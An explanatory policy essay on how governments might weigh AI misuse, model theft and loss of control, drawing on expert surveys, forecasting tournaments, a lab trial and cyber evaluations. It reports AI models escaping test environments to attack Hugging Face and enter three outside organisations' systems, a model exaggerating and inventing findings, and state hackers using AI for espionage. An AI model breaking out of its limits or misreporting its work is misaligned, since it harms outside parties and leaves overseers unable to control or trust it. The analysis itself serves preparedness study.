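# How governments should rank preparation for AI misuse, theft of AI systems and loss of control

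## The three scenarios and what it means to rank them

AI emergency preparedness is the part of public policy that deals with sudden, large-scale harm involving artificial intelligence. Its literature centres on three scenarios: people or companies use a powerful AI system to do great harm, someone steals such a system, or a system acts outside human control. Preparing for any of them takes officials, money and political attention, and governments have little of each to spare for AI. They have to decide, deliberately or by default, how much to devote to each emergency and how much other AI work to forgo for it.

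A report covered by Claims Journal (March 2024), informed by conversations with 200 people in government, cloud computing, security and AI, warned that thieves could steal advanced AI systems from American developers and use them against American interests, and that developers could lose control of the systems they were building. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) planned for both of these dangers and for a third, biological weapons made with a publicly available model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) sets the threshold for an AI catastrophe at deaths, injuries or property losses on the scale of a major natural disaster.

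### Misuse, theft and loss of control

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause serious harm, for example in a cyberattack or in making a weapon. In a 2026 case, some users used Claude, the model family of the American company Anthropic, for work that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and Anthropic banned and reported accounts. The phrase "could support" does not establish that anyone came close to making a weapon.

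A rogue developer is a company, or a group of people inside one, that builds or uses a powerful AI system in defiance of the law or of safety limits. It counts here as a form of misuse. In a hypothetical scenario by Wasil and colleagues, a company's safety team asks for a slower pace so that oversight can catch up, and the leadership refuses because it fears a less cautious competitor. Whether such a company is rogue or merely reckless depends partly on the rules that apply to it. Where no law limits what a developer may build, the leadership can refuse without violating anything but the company's own policy.

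Model theft means taking an AI system without permission, especially by copying its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The Reuters journalist Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of stolen weights are known, but that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation by Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers. It copies part of the model's ability but not its weights, so it yields less than theft does, and the number of distillation complaints is little evidence of how often weights are stolen.

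Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot easily stop it or undo the effects. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, reported that an autonomous attacker had struck its systems. Within days OpenAI acknowledged that the attacker was a set of its own models, which it had been testing internally (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). According to an essay in Small Wars Journal (2026), Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three instances in which its models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered the systems of three outside organisations.

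*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "loss of control" for something much worse, where systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". By that definition the July attack was only a warning, because the models broke out of a test but did not put themselves permanently beyond reach. The choice of definition can decide a ranking, because limited escapes happen and do limited damage, while the extreme version would do enormous damage but has not happened. An analyst who combines the frequency of limited escapes with the damage of the extreme version will rank loss of control far too high, and one who does the opposite will rank it far too low. Misuse has the same problem, because it ranges from online fraud to biological attack.

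The scenarios can also overlap or lead to one another. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes criminals who take over access to other people's models and use them to plan and run attacks, which is theft followed by misuse. Theft can also end in loss of control. Wasil and colleagues imagine a developer that stops work on a model because its safeguards are not ready. An insider then helps a foreign power copy the weights, and that power continues the work without the safeguards. The company whose leadership overrules its safety team later loses control of its own system. Bengio and colleagues raise the possibility that a person could simply instruct a system to escape oversight, which would be both misuse and loss of control.

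Much of the harm from theft comes later, through what the thief does with the model, so a ranking that counts the same attack under both theft and misuse counts it twice. The harm from theft alone is mostly lost advantage, and its size depends on who held that advantage. In the letters that Alper reports, US congressman Ro Khanna warned that Chinese theft of an advanced model could erase the American lead in AI. The Kenyan or Portuguese government might not count that as a loss.

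The second concerns response, because officials will often face an attack without knowing which scenario they are in. Hugging Face had to defend itself for days before anyone outside OpenAI could know that the attack came from a test that had gone wrong and not from a criminal. The list of scenarios is also incomplete. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* adds unforeseen incidents, such as unexpected interactions that cascade across connected systems. Both points favour some preparation that works whatever the cause.

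### Why nobody can recall a copied model

Modern AI models are networks of simple processing units joined by connections. During training, an algorithm works through enormous amounts of data and adjusts the strength of each connection whenever the model makes a mistake. The resulting strengths are called weights. A large model has billions of these numbers, and they store what it learned in training. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying its weights costs almost nothing by comparison. A thief still needs the hardware to run a large model, but in some cases gets full use of it for a tiny fraction of what the developer paid.

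A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on computers it controls or rents, and customers send their requests there. This let Anthropic notice what some users were doing and close their accounts. Once somebody else has a copy, they can run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see requests, close accounts or install a corrected version. They can also retrain the model or edit its weights until it stops refusing dangerous requests. This is routine with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under the usual search term for models modified in this way.

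A government could order a thief to delete the stolen weights, and the thief might obey, but the government could not check that no other copy existed. Wasil and colleagues conclude that after a theft the authorities have few options beyond an agreement with everyone who holds the weights. Lawful publication by the developer has much the same effect as theft, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats the spread of risk from published weights as irreversible.

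### Prevention, preparedness and recovery

A government can spend money to make an emergency less likely, to be ready when one comes, or to repair the damage afterwards. Prevention includes security rules for the buildings where model weights are stored. Preparedness means setting up, before an emergency, the means to detect it, decide who acts, respond and recover, such as a staffed hotline, a plan that names the agency in charge, and a drill that tests the plan. Recovery is the repair, such as restoring a power grid or rebuilding a company's systems, and it costs less when somebody has planned for it.

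Writers on the subject do not consistently distinguish preventing an emergency from preparing for one. Wasil and colleagues include efforts to prevent emergencies in their definition of preparedness, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* defines it by measures that make catastrophes less likely. A recommendation to "invest in preparedness" may therefore mean guarding data centres. The distinction affects the ranking because the right mix of prevention and preparation differs between scenarios. For theft, Wasil and colleagues want most of the effort to go into prevention because copying a model cannot be undone. Governments can still prepare for the aftermath of a theft, but in practice this means preparing for whoever has the copy to misuse it or lose control of it.

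To be prepared, a government also needs reports of AI incidents to reach somebody who has the authority to act and knows what to do with them. California, New York and the European Union have adopted requirements for companies to report such incidents, but The Future Society, a policy organisation, objects that "reporting is not response", since no US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

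Preparation can also change what a government is willing to do. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers extreme cases in which stopping an AI system would mean shutting down networks or even power supplies. Leaders who expect such a shutdown to kill people will hesitate. If hospitals have backup power, and the food supply can withstand the interruption, leaders are more likely to give the order in time. The argument is plausible but untested, because nobody has yet had to make such a decision. The Hugging Face attack is a smaller, practical example. The company's investigators found that the safeguards on leading closed models blocked their work, apparently misclassifying it as an attack, so they used open-weight models instead. Arranging access for investigators beforehand would be a simple form of preparation.

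### Why this falls to governments, and what else they have to do

The usual economic objection to leaving the whole matter to developers, who know their systems best, is that much of the harm falls on outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, was not a party to OpenAI's test. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, because a company has too little reason to make its product safer when others bear part of the harm, and one that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not.

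But that argument applies to almost any harm from AI, including biased hiring software, so it cannot explain why emergencies in particular need the state. Two other reasons are more specific. The first is that governments hold intelligence about foreign hackers and the legal power to compel. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, relays the view of Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official, that AI companies need access to classified threat assessments. Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* recounts that bipartisan legislation in the United States has raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems. No company could shut down a competitor's systems. The second reason is coordination. An attack that spreads from a developer's servers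 to banks and hospitals involves police, regulators, the armed forces and foreign governments, and a private firm has no authority to direct any of them.

The same governments have other AI work to do. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, and the list gives a fair idea of the competition:

- discrimination, where a system treats people worse because of race or gender, or works less well for some groups;
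- loss of privacy, where a system leaks personal data or infers private facts without consent;
- damage to employment, through automation, poorer jobs and wider inequality;
- disinformation, including propaganda and political manipulation on a large scale;
- concentration of power and wealth in the hands of those who own powerful AI systems.

The 24 entries include one for misuse for weapons and cyberattacks and one for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. Theft has no entry of its own, and the closest is the one on security vulnerabilities, which makes sense because theft is a route to other harms.

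A list of risks leaves out two large claims on the budget because governments regard them as opportunities: public-sector adoption (the use of AI in schools, hospitals and administration) and industrial policy (support for domestic AI companies, chips and data centres). In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the British minister Kanishka Narayan wrote of revitalised public services and economic transformation as well as security, and his Indian counterpart Ashwini Vaishnaw asked for fair access to computing power. Some of this competes directly with emergency work. A government that fears falling behind other countries may be reluctant to impose safety measures that slow its own developers. Governments are also short of skilled staff as well as money. Few officials can read a technical evaluation of an AI model, and an adoption programme needs them as much as an emergency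 unit does.

### Four questions, and the next dollar

Any ranking has to answer four questions about each emergency.

1. How likely is it, over a stated period and at a stated level of severity?
2. How bad would it be if the government were unprepared?
3. How much of that harm would preparation avert?
4. At what price?

The second question concerns the extra loss caused by a lack of preparation, not the whole loss. If a disaster would kill the same number of people with or without a plan, the plan is worth nothing, however terrible the disaster. The price in the fourth question includes more than public spending. Rosen suggests that isolating AI systems from outside networks and limiting employees' access would protect weights better but could slow the development of models, at a cost to companies and their customers. A formula can combine the four answers into a ranking only if they all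 refer to the same event.

Ranking risks uses the first two questions, but ranking actions needs all four, so the two orders can differ. In an invented example, one emergency has an expected loss (its probability multiplied by the loss if it happens) of $10 billion a year, and another has an expected loss of $2 billion. Spending $10 million on the first lowers its expected loss by $20 million, because nobody knows how to do much about it, while spending the same sum on the second lowers its expected loss by $100 million. The next $10 million is therefore better spent on the second, even though the first is the greater risk. After a few such payments the easy gains may run out and the answer may change, so the comparison has to be repeated for each additional sum.

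MIT's researchers came close to this distinction by asking the experts to judge severity twice, once assuming that governments and organisations carried on as before and once assuming that they took pragmatic, cost-effective steps. The experts expected the steps to help, but still saw considerable danger from weapons, cyberattacks and other risks. One of them called concentration of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because technical fixes do little to reverse it. The difference between the two judgements roughly answers the third question. But it covers all the steps together and leaves out their costs, so a finance ministry cannot use it to decide which step to pay for.

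Gruetzemacher's framework separates actions more finely. If regaining control of an AI system is impossible, a response plan has no value, and the only useful spending is what a government did earlier to make that outcome less likely, for instance on physical shutdown controls for energy infrastructure. If regaining control is possible but extremely costly, he distinguishes automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls, from deliberate measures against an AI system that resists. He judges that governments could introduce circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty, whereas the deliberate measures need national-security authorisation. A government could reasonably begin with circuit-breakers even if it feared an AI system that resists more.

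Some preparations are shared measures, meaning that they help in more than one scenario. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND, recommends stronger protection of model weights, which is also the main defence against theft and keeps weights away from people who would misuse them. Worried employees of AI companies could use a hotline to report a stolen model, a reckless executive or a system behaving strangely. Ranking by scenario undervalues shared measures because it counts only part of their benefit under each scenario.

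## How likely experts and forecasters think each scenario is

No AI catastrophe has yet happened on the scale that planners fear most, so officials can't estimate the likelihood of one from past events, as they can for floods. Estimates come from asking people instead, and the answers can differ by a factor of more than a thousand, depending on who answers and how "catastrophe" is defined.

The most detailed estimates come from the 272 experts behind MIT's list of 24 risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that this panel put the chance of AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 21% if nobody took new precautions. The same paper cites forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. A finance ministry would treat a one-in-five danger very differently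 from a one-in-ten-thousand danger, so it needs to know why the estimates differ.

### Three rounds with 272 experts

In a Delphi study, participants answer a questionnaire anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. Researchers use the method to let people learn from one another without deferring to whoever has the most status. Saeri and colleagues held their rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

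Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI risk and governance. They came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. About 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at companies developing the most advanced AI. The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or joined through professional networks. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than colleagues who ignore it.

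Participants gave probabilities only for risks they claimed to know about. Eighty-four claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, 125 in AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, and 34 in environmental harm. This meant that specialists in hiring discrimination didn't have to guess about bioweapons, but also that the people rating each risk had chosen to work on it, perhaps because it alarmed them.

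### What counted as a catastrophe

For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming "business as usual" (no new AI-specific precautions) and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations". The level definitions covered ten areas of harm, four of which appear here.

| Level | People | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democracy |
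|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | Brief local disruption | Slight irregularities |
| Minor | Injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | City-wide power cut | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Hospitals unable to function | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Nationwide internet blackout | Authoritarian takeover |
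| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Several countries without power | Global democratic collapse |

MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told participants to use the highest applicable level if a risk could cause several kinds of harm. The catastrophic level would therefore include both a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody and human extinction. If the thresholds of $100 billion and a million deaths are equivalent, each life is valued at $100,000, far below the millions of dollars that American regulators use. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not match, suggesting, for example, that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

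The scale also leaves some losses unclassified. The team first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They did not raise the upper limit of the "severe" level to match, so a $50 billion loss fits no level.

### The panel's estimates

The table gives the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm over the five years to late 2030. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts.

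| Risk | People claiming expertise | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

"AI misalignment" refers to systems that act against human goals or values. "Competitive dynamics" refers to a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The intervals overlap so much that another panel could easily rank the five in a different order. They also measure only the variation among experts, and a large panel can agree closely on a wrong number.

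Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates, because they did not ask for a joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. The 24 risks also mix causes with results. If a developer in a hurry released a system that helped someone build a bioweapon, the same deaths could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

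The experts estimated that pragmatic mitigations would reduce the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by nine percentage points and from misalignment by eight. Both are cuts of a little under half, so the estimates don't clearly show that the experts thought one risk easier to reduce than the other. Saeri and colleagues cannot tell whether the larger reductions reflect effective remedies, remedies already under way, or higher starting estimates that left more room for reduction. They also deliberately kept their description of the mitigations short, so one participant may have imagined voluntary testing and another a strict licensing law.

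In MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, the panel's ranking of risks by severity differs from its ranking by chance of catastrophe. The severity score is an average of five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), weighted by their probability. A risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm would score 2.55. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49. False information came fifth at 3.44, ahead of misalignment, although the panel gave it only a 12.8% chance of catastrophe.

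This can happen because the average treats every step on the scale as equally large. A risk certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm, though the first might cost $50 million and the second might kill two million people. An emergency planner has more reason to look at the probability of catastrophic harm than at the average.

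### Fitting the answers to misuse, loss of control and theft

The panel rated 24 risks, none of which exactly matches one of the three emergencies. But the study does compare misuse with malfunction, which few earlier surveys had done systematically, according to Saeri and colleagues. They note that earlier surveys, including *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace and colleagues, assessed the danger from AI as a whole.

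The closest entry to misuse is "weapons and cyberattacks". It covers criminals who write malware and people who design biological weapons, but also states that build autonomous weapons. An expert who expected a war with a million deaths and heavy use of AI could have put points on the catastrophic level without expecting any criminal or terrorist to succeed. A ministry planning for terrorism therefore cannot tell how much of the 21% is about terrorism. Fraud and disinformation are covered by separate entries, but no entry covers a rogue developer.

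Dangerous capabilities, the entry with the highest figure (21.5%), is even harder to use. It covers abilities such as deception, weapons design, cyber-offence and self-proliferation (an AI system spreading copies of itself), whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned system or a malfunction. Saeri and colleagues explain that a harm belongs under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could happen with or without such a person. They say an AI system that helps make a bioweapon could plausibly belong in both. So the 21.5% cannot be assigned wholly to misuse or to loss of control, and adding it to the figure for either would count some disasters twice.

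Loss of control corresponds most closely to misalignment, at about 17%. But operators may still be able to switch off a misaligned system, and Bengio and colleagues' strict definition of loss of control is much narrower than misalignment. Some incidents also fit more than one category. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models broke out of a test, which suggests misalignment, but they did so with hacking skills that belong under dangerous capabilities. Because more than one model took part, the attack could also fit "multi-agent risks", which covers harm from interactions between AI systems.

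The participants disagreed about misalignment. In the last round, they read an AI-generated summary of one another's reasons. Some thought the danger implausible with current designs because they saw no real goals in the systems, while others thought it unlikely but said it could develop very fast. One expected that by 2030 leading models could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own, which would allow sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Another described a less dramatic possibility, in which many AI agents each cause modest losses that add up to billions of dollars.

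If weapons and cyberattacks represent misuse and misalignment represents loss of control, the panel thought misuse somewhat more likely to be catastrophic, at 21% against 17%. The difference is too small to support a ranking. The interval for weapons and cyberattacks extends down to 15.1%, below the 17% for misalignment, and the two figures come from different, though probably overlapping, groups of specialists. People who study these dangers closely seem to regard the two as roughly comparable, so their estimates don't give a government a reason to plan for only one.

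The only one of the 24 risks close to model theft is AI security vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that let attackers access or manipulate AI systems. Under pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five stayed above 10%. AI security vulnerabilities were not among those five, so the estimate for them lies between 5% and 10%. However, the participants' published comments on this risk are more about hijacked AI agents, leaked passwords and keys, and tampered software than about copied weights. One participant called a catastrophe from such weaknesses unlikely but plausible, for instance through the computers that run essential services.

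None of the figures from Saeri and colleagues can be used as the probability of theft. A thief who copied model weights would also take confidential intellectual property, and the study classes that loss under privacy. The harm that followed might appear under either weapons and cyberattacks or dangerous capabilities. The study mentions the security of weights only as a safeguard that developers could adopt.

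### Problems with asking for such probabilities

Some participants seem to have added up many small losses. One wrote that scams in Australia alone already cost around $10 billion a year and doubted that anyone could keep the global cost of AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years. The question asked about total harm over the period, so millions of separate frauds could count as a catastrophe without any single emergency. The panel's figures may therefore overstate the chance of the sudden disasters that governments prepare for, and a hotline or crisis drill would do little about many small losses.

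Others were unsure what to compare the harm with. One participant asked whether the study meant all harm in which AI played a part or only harm that would not have happened without it. The example was a medical formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so that fewer of them receive transplants. If the realistic alternative is a blood test that these patients could not afford, the formula may cause fewer deaths than it first appears to. The same doubt applies to cybercrime, which existed before modern AI. A participant who counted every large cyberattack involving AI would give a far higher probability than one who counted only the damage that AI added.

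The answer format may have raised the lowest probabilities. Psychologists have found that people who distribute points among several boxes tend to spread them too evenly, a habit called partition dependence. With five boxes, an even spread puts 20% on catastrophe, close to the figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. Even spreading can't fully explain the panel's answers on these two risks, because it would give an average severity of 3 and they scored 3.49. But it could help to explain why the panel gave even exposure to toxic content, such as hate speech and pornography, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with mitigations in place. One participant who thought such an outcome unlikely still kept "a small tail risk".

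An average can also hide disagreement. If a quarter of a panel answered 70% and the rest answered 5%, the average would be about 21%, roughly four times what most of the panel answered. Saeri and colleagues report that disagreement about severity was greatest over the probability of catastrophe. Disagreement was larger for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, which have no historical record to base an estimate on, than for risks such as cybercrime.

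These problems weaken one of the study's main arguments. Saeri and colleagues write that under many risk management frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable" and would probably require action. MIT's summary extends this claim to most established frameworks. Two of their sources are guidelines for dam safety. But engineers can inspect a dam, model the pressure on it and study previous failures, whereas Saeri and colleagues say the panel's figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The case for action is very strong if those figures are even roughly right, but the dam guidelines are not evidence that they are.

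### Why forecasting tournaments give much lower numbers

Participants in a forecasting tournament assign probabilities to precisely defined events, and organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. If an event is decades away or would kill the organisers, they have to judge the forecasts by the participants' arguments with each other and their records elsewhere. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results Karger and colleagues published in 2023, brought together specialists and superforecasters, people who have made unusually accurate predictions in the past. According to Saeri and colleagues, its forecasters gave AI a roughly 3% chance of causing human extinction this century.

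Tournament estimates of the chance of a catastrophe for 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%. The Delphi study's figure for dangerous capabilities, 21.5%, is about 60 times the top of that range and more than 2,000 times the bottom. However, the tournament used a far stricter definition of a catastrophe, which required about 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the Delphi study.

The stricter definition could explain more of this difference if disasters become rarer quickly as they grow. Going from one million deaths to 800 million takes almost three tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase makes a disaster four times less likely, the stricter definition lowers the probability by a factor of about 56, which accounts for nearly all the difference between 21.5% and 0.35%. If each increase only halves the probability, the factor is about 7.5 and an eightfold difference remains. For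 the definition alone to lower 21.5% to 0.01%, each tenfold increase would have to make a disaster about 14 times less likely.

Nobody knows the true rate for AI. Some dangers may not taper off smoothly, because a pathogen that kills a million people may be able to kill many more, whereas the damage from an attack on one country's power grid is naturally limited. The Delphi definition is also looser than a comparison of deaths suggests, because a $100 billion loss meets it even if nobody dies. Together these differences could plausibly explain the whole gap between the Delphi figure and the tournament's higher estimates. However, another difference would tend to make the Delphi figure lower, because it covers only one of 24 risks while the tournament asked about AI as a whole.

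The lowest estimates are harder to explain by differences in definition alone, and the choice of respondents probably matters a great deal. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. If the 0.35% came from specialists and the 0.01% from superforecasters, as that pattern suggests, then the specialists' estimate was 35 times higher for the same definition. The gap could well be smaller for a $100 billion cyberattack, which resembles past events more closely and leaves less room for disagreement.

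Superforecasters, unlike most of the Delphi panel, have a record that can be checked. But that record comes largely from questions that resolve within months or a few years and have plenty of precedents, such as those about elections and economic statistics. It is unclear how well their skill carries over to a technology that changes quickly and a disaster that has never happened. Specialists know more about how the systems work, but people who already feared AI are more likely to have become specialists in its dangers. Neither group's estimates seem reliable enough to justify discarding the other's.

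Timing may also have played a part. The tournament's forecasters answered before its results appeared in 2023, when AI systems were much weaker than those the Delphi panel considered in late 2025. Some of the forecasters might give higher figures today.

Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent, "within an order of magnitude", with probabilities that members of the public post on forecasting platforms. They cite a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. This is a weak check because an order of magnitude below 21% is about 2%, and the Metaculus question sets a death threshold a thousand times lower than theirs and a financial threshold twice as high.

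### How much the incidents of 2026 should change the estimates

The Delphi panel gave its last answers in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and before Anthropic found that its own models had entered three organisations' systems. One participant doubted that any AI tool was yet advanced enough to create its own goals. That participant might answer differently now, although the attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test and does not necessarily show that the models had goals of their own.

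How far the limited escapes in the summer of 2026 should change someone's estimate of catastrophe depends on how much more likely they thought such incidents were if a catastrophe was coming. If they expected the escapes either way, they have learned little. If they thought the escapes twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, they should double their odds. Doubling the odds would raise the panel's 17% for misalignment to about 29% and the tournament's 0.35% to about 0.7%, so the two estimates would still differ by a factor of about 40.

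## Misuse and rogue developers: the evidence and what government can change

Forecasts that differ this much give officials little help with misuse. Examining the steps an attacker has to take is more useful, because researchers and companies have evidence about several of them, and a government can interfere with some much more easily than others.

### From intent to harm

Someone who wants to do harm with AI needs access to a capable model and, if the developer has added safeguards, a way past them. The model may supply some of the knowledge they lack, but they still have to find the other skills and any materials, carry out the attack and defeat whatever protects the target. A government has options at every step. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps these steps for biological and cyber attacks and marks where outside measures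 could interrupt them.

| Step | What a government can do |
|---|---|
| Access to a capable model | Require identity checks on customers, or limit who may use the most dangerous functions |
| Getting past safeguards | Test safeguards before release and require developers to watch for misuse |
| Missing skills and materials | Control dangerous materials and check who orders them |
| Carrying out the attack | Share intelligence, investigate suspects and protect likely targets |
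| Damage | Prepare hospitals, backup systems and public warnings |

*Converging Risks* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), treats risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. If these factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the risk, so a government should start with whichever is cheapest to halve. But attackers adapt, and someone turned away by one developer can try another. Strict identity checks at a single company may therefore achieve little, whereas a stock of vaccine or a spare electrical transformer helps regardless of which model the attacker used.

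Biological and cyber attacks also differ in the physical resources they require. As Chin points out, a cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, which leaves a government no materials to control. A would-be bioterrorist needs a laboratory and supplies, and may attract attention while getting them.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For an untrained person, the hardest part of making a biological weapon may be the laboratory work, because people learn much of it by doing. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI makes up for that lack of practice. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. The participants worked alone on tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half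 could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the team tracked. After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

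AI seems to have helped people more with getting started than with finishing. The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and chemicals, and novices would have struggled to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because videos show good technique.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. They overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help, which is a small reason to be cautious about forecasts of AI catastrophe too.

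The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain their own materials, and used models without the safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) that developers normally run. But a determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and use better models. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial, was available only for about the last two weeks, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

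The trial is reasonable evidence that AI had not given beginners the skills of a virologist by mid-2025. It doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who can tell a good answer from a bad one and whose use of AI may matter more. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and Chin notes that investigators traced them to someone with expert knowledge and sophisticated equipment. This gives governments a reason to want both checks on materials and security inside legitimate laboratories, since a model's safeguards address only the advice it gives.

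### Cyberattacks, from assistance to automation

About fifty experts who met in Washington in July 2025 broadly agreed that AI had changed cyberattacks only gradually. Phishing and stolen passwords still worked, so criminals had little reason to try anything new, according to FAS's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). That judgement was outdated within two months, when Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its model Claude. According to the company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that it believes the Chinese state sponsored had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

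Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the group's operators had to check its results. Anthropic is the only source for most of the details, and it can see only what people do with its own models.

Tests give some idea of what attackers could do next. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, was the first to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview failed a second test, built around an industrial control system, but a newer version passed it in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. The company network had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalise the model for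 actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) places the company's Astra model at the "Critical" level of its cybersecurity scale, the first model to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI set the threshold and judged the result itself, so a government that relies on the designation is relying on the company's own judgment.

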